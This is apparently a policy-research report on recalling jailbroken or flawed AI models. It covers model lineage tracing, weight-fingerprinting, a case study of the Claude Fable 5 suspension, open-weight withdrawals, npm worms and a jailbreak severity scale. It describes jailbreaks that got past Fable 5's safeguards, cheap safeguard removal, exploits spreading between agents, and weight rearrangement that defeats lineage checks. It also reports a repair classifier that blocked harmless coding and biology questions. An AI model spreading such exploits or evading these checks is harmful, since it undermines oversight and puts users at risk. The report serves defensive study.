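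A new fine-tune of a repaired parent model starts with the repair but may lose it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. In later tests, however, both Laya fine-tunes resisted the attacks better than the released model did, even without special training. People can also remove safeguards deliberately. In 2026, two US congressional committees put the cost of doing so for one leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A recall team would therefore have to retest a repaired model after every round of training or compression.

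### How much of the family tree is public

Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they built theirs from, but does not require it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of about 1.5 million models had a listed parent. In the newest survey, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a usable parent for 750,495 of them, or 29%. After they removed faulty links, about 24% of all models still had one.

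These percentages understate the share of derivatives whose parent is declared, because some models without a declared parent were trained from scratch. If half of the undeclared models had no parent, people would have declared a parent for about 45% of derivatives. Nobody has measured the true share.

The surveys disagree about how many models are documented. Laufer and colleagues found model cards, the pages that describe a model, for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues report that more than half have none. Where cards exist, they become less informative from parent model to derivative. The parent's card is about twice as long, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated.

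Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence terms. But Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma derivative's licence differs from its parent's, the new licence is most often a permissive one without that requirement. A developer therefore cannot rely on licence terms to ensure that a safety notice is passed on to later derivatives.

The recorded part of the tree is mostly shallow. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent in Laufer and colleagues' data, only 21% have a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent, though some chains run to nearly 40 generations. In Wei and colleagues' network, about 95% of derivatives have no recorded descendants. Adapters make up 41% of the recorded derivatives, fine-tunes 37%, compressed versions 19% and merges 2%, so the lack of transfer tests on merges affects few models.

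Most models have no descendants, while a handful have thousands. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network contains 299,490 models, or 44% of the total, and includes descendants of Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Models in this group do not necessarily share a weakness, because a single merge is enough to connect two unrelated families. If one popular base model has a flaw, however, a notice on its page and those of its direct children would reach most of its recorded family.

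Use is also concentrated. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that in October 2022, 44% of the repositories on Hugging Face had model cards, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation. If declarations of parent models follow the same pattern as model cards, the public record covers a much larger share of the models people use than of all models.

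### Inferring a missing parent

When the record names no parent, the weights may reveal one. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to those of any unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that uses this to compare a model with 37 well-known base models:

1. It reads a sample of the weights from fixed positions, about 100–300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. This takes about two minutes.
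2. It treats each sample as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two. Nearly identical weights score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.
3. It combines this score with three other comparisons into a probability of descent. It names a parent only at 90% or above, and reports anything from 50% to 90% as inconclusive.

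The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. Because the test was small, the true detection rate could be as low as 79% and the false-alarm rate as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Searching the whole repository would mean comparing the 1.8 million models without a declared parent with 37 base models, which takes about 67 million comparisons. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, far too low for this test to detect, would produce more than 6,000 wrong matches. At two minutes per model, the search would take one computer nearly seven years, or a hundred computers 25 days, so somebody would have to build the index before an incident and keep it up to date.

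Merges need a further step. The sample y from a merged model is approximately a weighted average of the samples x₁, x₂ and so on from its parents:

```
y ≈ w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …        w₁ + w₂ + … = 1
```

The tool finds the weights w that fit best. For a merge of three models with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The tool requires a list of candidate parents. If the true parent is missing from the list, the tool may spread the weight over more distant ancestors.

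Some changes to a model make the comparison fail. The tool found no match when a developer had built a new model by adding layers to an old one, and it could not judge a model in one common compressed format. An owner can defeat three of the four comparisons by deliberately rearranging the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes another way to compare weights, shows that earlier approaches can fail to tell models apart in many situations. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights, although Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can link two models' weaknesses.

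Comparing outputs can fill part of this gap. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model on 250 inputs and measures how similar the resulting predictions are. This method also works for models that share no weights. It is meant to suggest possible relationships for closer study, because similar behaviour can have causes other than descent.

People may also claim a false parent, for example to make a model look trustworthy. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests a forgery in which someone trains a fake parent to imitate the child's answers. The fakes scored 0.31 or 0.32 on a similarity measure, below the 0.7 needed for acceptance.

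A match is statistical evidence, and owners may contest it. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was unusually similar to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

### Tracing models compared with tracing people

Despite these gaps, an inherited weakness is in some ways easier to trace than a human disease. People forget whom they met, cannot name strangers and may refuse to answer. A model's declared parent is on public record before anything goes wrong, and that record does not degrade with time. If the record is missing, investigators can often identify the parent from the weights without the owner's help.

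Testing models is also easier than testing people, who each need a separate test. Identical copies of a model have the same weakness, so one test of a published file covers every unmodified copy. Investigators can run the test on their own computers without disconnecting anyone's service. Most recorded families are shallow, so investigators rarely have to follow more than one or two links from the parent.

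Public information about a model's lineage also helps attackers. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only which public model a company started from, and their strongest method often succeeded with that knowledge alone. But hiding the parent model would give limited protection, since many of their jailbreaks also worked on fine-tunes of other models.

Lineage shows which models are likely to be susceptible, but not which deployments are compromised, which agents exchange messages, or who runs a given copy.

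### Models inside products

Public surveys miss every model that nobody uploads. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models in private than the public repositories contain, but give no count. The surveys would also miss the company in Tan and colleagues' scenario, which fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result to itself, and any service that resells access to a model under another name.

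A congressional investigation in 2026 shows how hard such use is to see. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) hosts the full text, and the House Select Committee on China released it as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairs' first finding is that such models are widely used in the American economy but that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

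The committees' main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so Alibaba's sales records would not have shown that Airbnb used its models. The committees learned these details through document requests and briefings, which a developer running a recall could not demand.

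The chairs warn that removal could be slow. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports them as warning that removing the models would take several years. In their own foreword, however, the chairs use "years" for embedded foreign technology in general and write that replacing AI derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated six months for one model that is part of a larger system.

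The chairs are arguing for American alternatives, and their main concern is Chinese influence, not jailbreaks. They also studied companies they already suspected of using the models, so their examples cannot show how common the practice is. Still, the replacement figures matter for a recall. A company could switch off a flawed model in minutes, but if replacing it takes six months, the company has a strong reason to keep it running. Repairing the model in place would avoid the choice between running a flawed model and going without one.

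### A range for coverage

None of these sources measures coverage (α) directly. Coverage is a share of deployments, but the surveys count published models, and a published model can have no users or a hundred thousand. The estimate therefore has to treat identifying a model's parent separately from identifying who runs the model.

| What a recall team would need to know | Estimated share | Basis |
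|---|---|---|
| The parent of a published model, counting every model equally | 24–29%, or more if many undeclared models have no parent | Wei and colleagues |
| The parent of a published model, weighted by downloads | Perhaps as high as 90% | The pattern for model cards in *What's documented in AI?* |
| Who runs a downloaded copy | 0–30% | A judgement, since nobody has measured it |

The last row limits α for copies outside any provider's control. Its lower end reflects the lack of any public record of who downloaded a copy or where they run it. The upper end assumes that owners are as easy to reach as a model's parent is to look up, which is generous, because thousands of strangers may run a model whose parent is on record. Even if a team could reach the owner, it might find that nobody had logged the copy's messages.

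Hosted deployments are different, because the provider can usually identify the customer's account. If a share h of the vulnerable deployments is hosted and fully logged, and a share r of the downloaded copies is visible, overall coverage is

```
α = h + (1 − h)·r
```

For an exploit that spreads only among downloaded copies, h is zero and α is at most 30%. Under the closed-form threshold, tracing can then contain the exploit only if its R0 is below about 1.08, even if every notice is timely. The early R among the 30 simulated assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* was 1.3 to 2.1.

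In a mixed population, the result depends mostly on h, the share of vulnerable deployments that are hosted and logged. At R0 = 2, tracing needs 81% coverage. With r between 0 and 30%, that requires h to be at least 73–81%, and even that may not be enough if the hidden copies infect mainly each other. For a model that its developer never releases, h could be close to 1, provided customers log what their agents send. For open-weight models, no survey reports what share of deployments run on a provider's servers. Cloud companies could supply much of the missing data by counting the open-weight models they run for customers.

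## Case reports of recalls and outbreaks

A model that stays on its developer's servers should be the easiest kind to recall. Claude Fable 5 is one of these, and its suspension in June 2026 left an unusually precise record of how long each step took.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, available to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both.

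The timeline below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the company's later account of the redeployment. The two evening times come from a blog post with the same title as the statement by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who ran a script that called the model about once a minute until it stopped responding.

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
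|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control order reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works for Willison in two Anthropic products |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering Willison's script |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
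| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 on its own services, and three cloud platforms follow |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. According to CNAS, officials had also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. The letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern.

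Anthropic's own description of the two models is an argument for acting first. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a serious bypass could give the public an ability that Anthropic meant only for trusted partners. Officials also had reason to doubt that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agent tasks within days.

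Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that this one was minor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

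The comparison is good evidence that an attacker could have obtained the outputs in Amazon's report elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more if someone had developed it further. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and it mentioned the exploit code only in its second statement. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and considered both extraordinarily strong.

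On 29 July the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of what it costs to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had its new safeguards by then, so the result does not show how strong the original ones were.

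### Shutdown, selection and repair

By Willison's account, the shutdown took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order. Anthropic did not have to find out who knew the technique or whom they had told, because a central shutdown reaches every deployment of a hosted model. Tracing would have been of little use, since people were sharing a technique rather than deployments infecting one another.

A few hours may be fast enough for a technique that people learn from one another, but it could be far too slow for an exploit that passes between agents. If each transmission took 90 seconds, as in the single timed trace from *AgentWorm*, about 185 could happen in a row in 4 hours and 38 minutes. At the early R of 1.66 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an outbreak that started from one agent would pass a million cases in fewer than 30 generations, unless it ran out of agents to infect. The full turnaround was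 also longer than 4 hours and 38 minutes, since it began when Amazon's researchers first got past the safeguards.

The order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic had complete coverage in the sense that it controlled every account, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The threshold formulas have no term for this missing information, because they assume that a tracer who can see a case also knows whether to isolate it.

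Selection worked better for Mythos 5, because its users were organisations that Anthropic and the government could name. Some of them regained access before the public got Fable 5 back. Other companies may now collect more information about their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

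However, nationality would have been a poor guide to who was dangerous, because even with a perfect nationality check, every American who knew the technique could still have used it. Usage records would have been more relevant. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days, so the records should have covered all public use of it. Anthropic does not say in either statement whether it searched them for earlier uses of the technique.

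Restoring Fable 5 took more than 18 days, over 90 times as long as shutting it down. Engineering accounts for only part of that time, since Anthropic and the government were also reviewing the evidence, testing the safeguards and negotiating. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter of 26 June in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited weeks of negotiation with "significant progress". The delay therefore reflects the length of the dispute, and the repair may have been ready sooner.

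The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. It protects every user of the hosted model at once, like the retrained classifiers in the *Rapid Response* experiments. A filter that stopped 99% of transmissions between agents would reduce any R0 below 100 to less than 1, the epidemic threshold. But a person can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Anthropic says what does get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

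The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, users complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. Models of disease control often leave out the harm done by false alarms, but here false alarms affected a large number of users every day.

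The suspension would have done more harm if customers had had nothing to switch to. The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. DoorDash, by contrast, estimated that replacing one of its open-weight models would take six months. An operator with a substitute ready can justify isolating a model on weaker evidence.

A shutdown also leaves agents' memories and files in place, and Matsuoka adds that replacing the model does not remove a malicious add-on. If an exploit had been spreading between agents running on Fable 5, many could have come back online on 1 July still carrying it. The repair would then have had to stop the stored exploit as well as new attempts.

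### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

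| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

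If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another known flaw.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

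By this logic, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero, because weaker models produced the same results. An official who suspected that the technique could reach Mythos 5's full abilities would use a different baseline and score the finding much higher. The scale makes this disagreement easier to state, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

At present the developer usually decides whether and when to fix a reported jailbreak. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak, according to the article.

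CNAS proposes giving the task to the government, through a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity before anyone chooses a response. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. In June, the public lost access while the severity was still disputed.

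None of the four criteria in the draft CJS scale covers whether an exploit can pass from one agent to another or how many connected deployments could receive it, which is a serious gap for containment. A contagious exploit that unlocks little could therefore rate low and still compromise thousands of agents. CNAS's own proposed scale comes slightly closer to measuring spread, because it also grades whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout an agent's extended work.

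The promised response time has a similar weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An exploit can keep spreading during that confirmation, so the time it takes is also part of the turnaround. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before an assessment begins.

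The scale was still not a settled standard five months after the suspension. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The proposal grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft.

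### Open weights withdrawn after release

Developers have also withdrawn open-weight models, with much less effect. The best-known case is WizardLM-2, a family of language models that a Microsoft research team published on 15 April 2024 and took down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the files, and they uploaded copies of the original, untested models to Hugging Face under other account names. Commercial hosting companies later offered the largest of these models as a service.

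Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open speech generator, in August 2025. It disabled the code repository on 5 September because people were using the tool in ways Microsoft had not intended, but users had already copied the code and the largest model. Around 1 November 2025, Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations about her. Developers could still use Gemma through a programming interface, and downloaded copies were unaffected.

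None of these withdrawals was a response to a jailbreak, but a jailbreak would not have made the copies easier to reach. The speed of the withdrawal matters mainly at the start. At gpt-oss-120b's download rate of about 100,000 a day, even a one-day delay would put a model on many machines.

Deleting a model's official page may reduce the share of copies that a recall reaches. People who still want the model will get it from re-uploads, whose owners may not record where the files came from. The developer also loses the most obvious place to post a warning. If the people running the model can repair the flaw, it would probably be better to keep the page, replace the files with a repaired version and explain which older versions are affected.

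### The Shai-Hulud worms

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no real case of the full attack he describes, in which a hidden compromise reaches many agents and a later trigger makes them destructive together. The closest real outbreak is a pair of computer worms that struck npm in 2025. npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own software.

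The first worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through package developers. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* describes how, when a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole their credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their own packages. Other developers then installed those versions.

Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the worm's first infections to 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. The security company Socket disclosed the worm on 15 September, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), so detection took between 6 and 30 hours. Bursts of infected packages continued until 16 September, and the victims included packages from the security company CrowdStrike. On 23 September, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put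 the total at more than 500 packages. CERT/CC described the number as still growing on 29 September, though part of the growth may have come from investigators finding older infections.

npm's operators removed the infected packages and tightened the rules for publishing. GitHub, which owns npm, also blocked new uploads that carried known signs of the worm. This works like the content filters that Moore and colleagues simulated against Code-Red.

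A second worm followed ten weeks later. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week, or about 120,000 an hour, although many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. According to the security site BeyondMachines, the outbreak ran undetected for about three days, from 21 to 24 November. Microsoft's records, reproduced in Berrueta's *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026), suggest a shorter delay, since Microsoft first saw the worm's files on 24 November. It last saw them on 1 December, a week after the outbreak was detected.

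npm was still vulnerable after the September clean-up. Removing an infected package ends one case, but a developer whose credentials still work can be infected again or used by another attacker. npm had planned to revoke its older, less secure credentials, but the second worm arrived before the deadline. In epidemic terms, the registry had removed most of the infectious cases but left most of the population susceptible. Goldberg Security reports a further successor in 2026, "Mini Shai-Hulud", which also reached PyPI, the Python package registry. npm can't remove packages from PyPI because someone else runs it.

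npm had several advantages that a recall of AI deployments would lack. It has a complete list of its packages and versions, it knows which account published each one, and it can remove any of them centrally. Anyone can also download a package and inspect it, which is how outside companies such as Socket can raise the alarm. Even so, counts of the packages infected in November ranged from 492 to 1,000, because a complete list of packages does not show which ones are infected.

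Nobody, including npm, had a list of the infected computers or their owners. BeyondMachines publicly told developers to search their own systems, delete infected packages and replace every credential that the worm might have stolen.

The hidden computers mattered less than hidden AI agents would, because the worm had to alternate between packages and people. If one infected package compromises a publishing accounts on average, and each account infects b packages, the worm grows when

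```
a·b > 1
```

BeyondMachines counts over 350 compromised accounts in November. With Datadog's 796 packages, that gives about 2.3 infected packages per compromised account (b), so the worm could sustain itself once each infected package led to more than 0.44 newly compromised accounts on average. In this cycle, computers infect each other only through packages, so if npm had stopped every infected upload, spread through npm would have ended even if nobody had found any infected computers.

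In next-generation matrix terms, the hidden part of the npm outbreak had a reproduction number of zero when it was cut off from the registry. Independent copies of an AI agent can pass files and messages directly to one another, so their reproduction number could be above 1.

### Who can order a recall

Only a developer or host that controls a model can switch it off directly, so a legal order has to go through them. The US Commerce Department issued the order in the Fable 5 case, an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its power over exports, which CNAS says no government had previously used to restrict an AI model. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so the recall applied to everyone.

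Export controls are an awkward way to recall a faulty technology because they regulate who may receive it, not the fault itself. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. In the meantime, it has voluntarily promised to notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks and to let them test its new safeguards.

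Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original 2024 timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

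The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built on models. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. That deadline may be reasonable for a defective product, but if agents pass on an exploit within minutes, the company would have to isolate them much sooner, on its own initiative or under an agreement it had made in advance.

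None of these powers works on a copy whose owner nobody can identify, so the publisher of an open-weight model could comply with a recall order while downloaded copies kept running.

### Coverage, turnaround and outcome

The times are not directly comparable because the cases differ in what people were trying to contain. For the worms, turnaround means the time until somebody identified the outbreak, because removing the infected packages took longer and had no single end date.

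| Case | Coverage | Turnaround | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | All access to the hosted model | 4 hours 38 minutes from order to shutdown, as Willison measured it | Complete shutdown; the model returned with a new classifier after more than 18 days |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The official files, but no downloaded copies | About a day from release to withdrawal | Copies kept circulating, and hosting companies offered the model as a service |
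| VibeVoice, 2025 | The official repository, but no copies elsewhere | Less than two weeks from release to withdrawal | Users' copies remained available |
| Gemma, 2025 | One website for trying out models | Within days of the senator's complaint | Other access and downloaded copies continued |
| First Shai-Hulud worm, September 2025 | Every package on npm, but not the infected computers | 6–30 hours to disclosure | Over 500 infected packages; npm removed them, but a similar worm struck ten weeks later |
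| Second Shai-Hulud worm, November 2025 | The same | Up to three days to detection | 796 infected packages by Datadog's count; Microsoft still saw the worm's files a week later |
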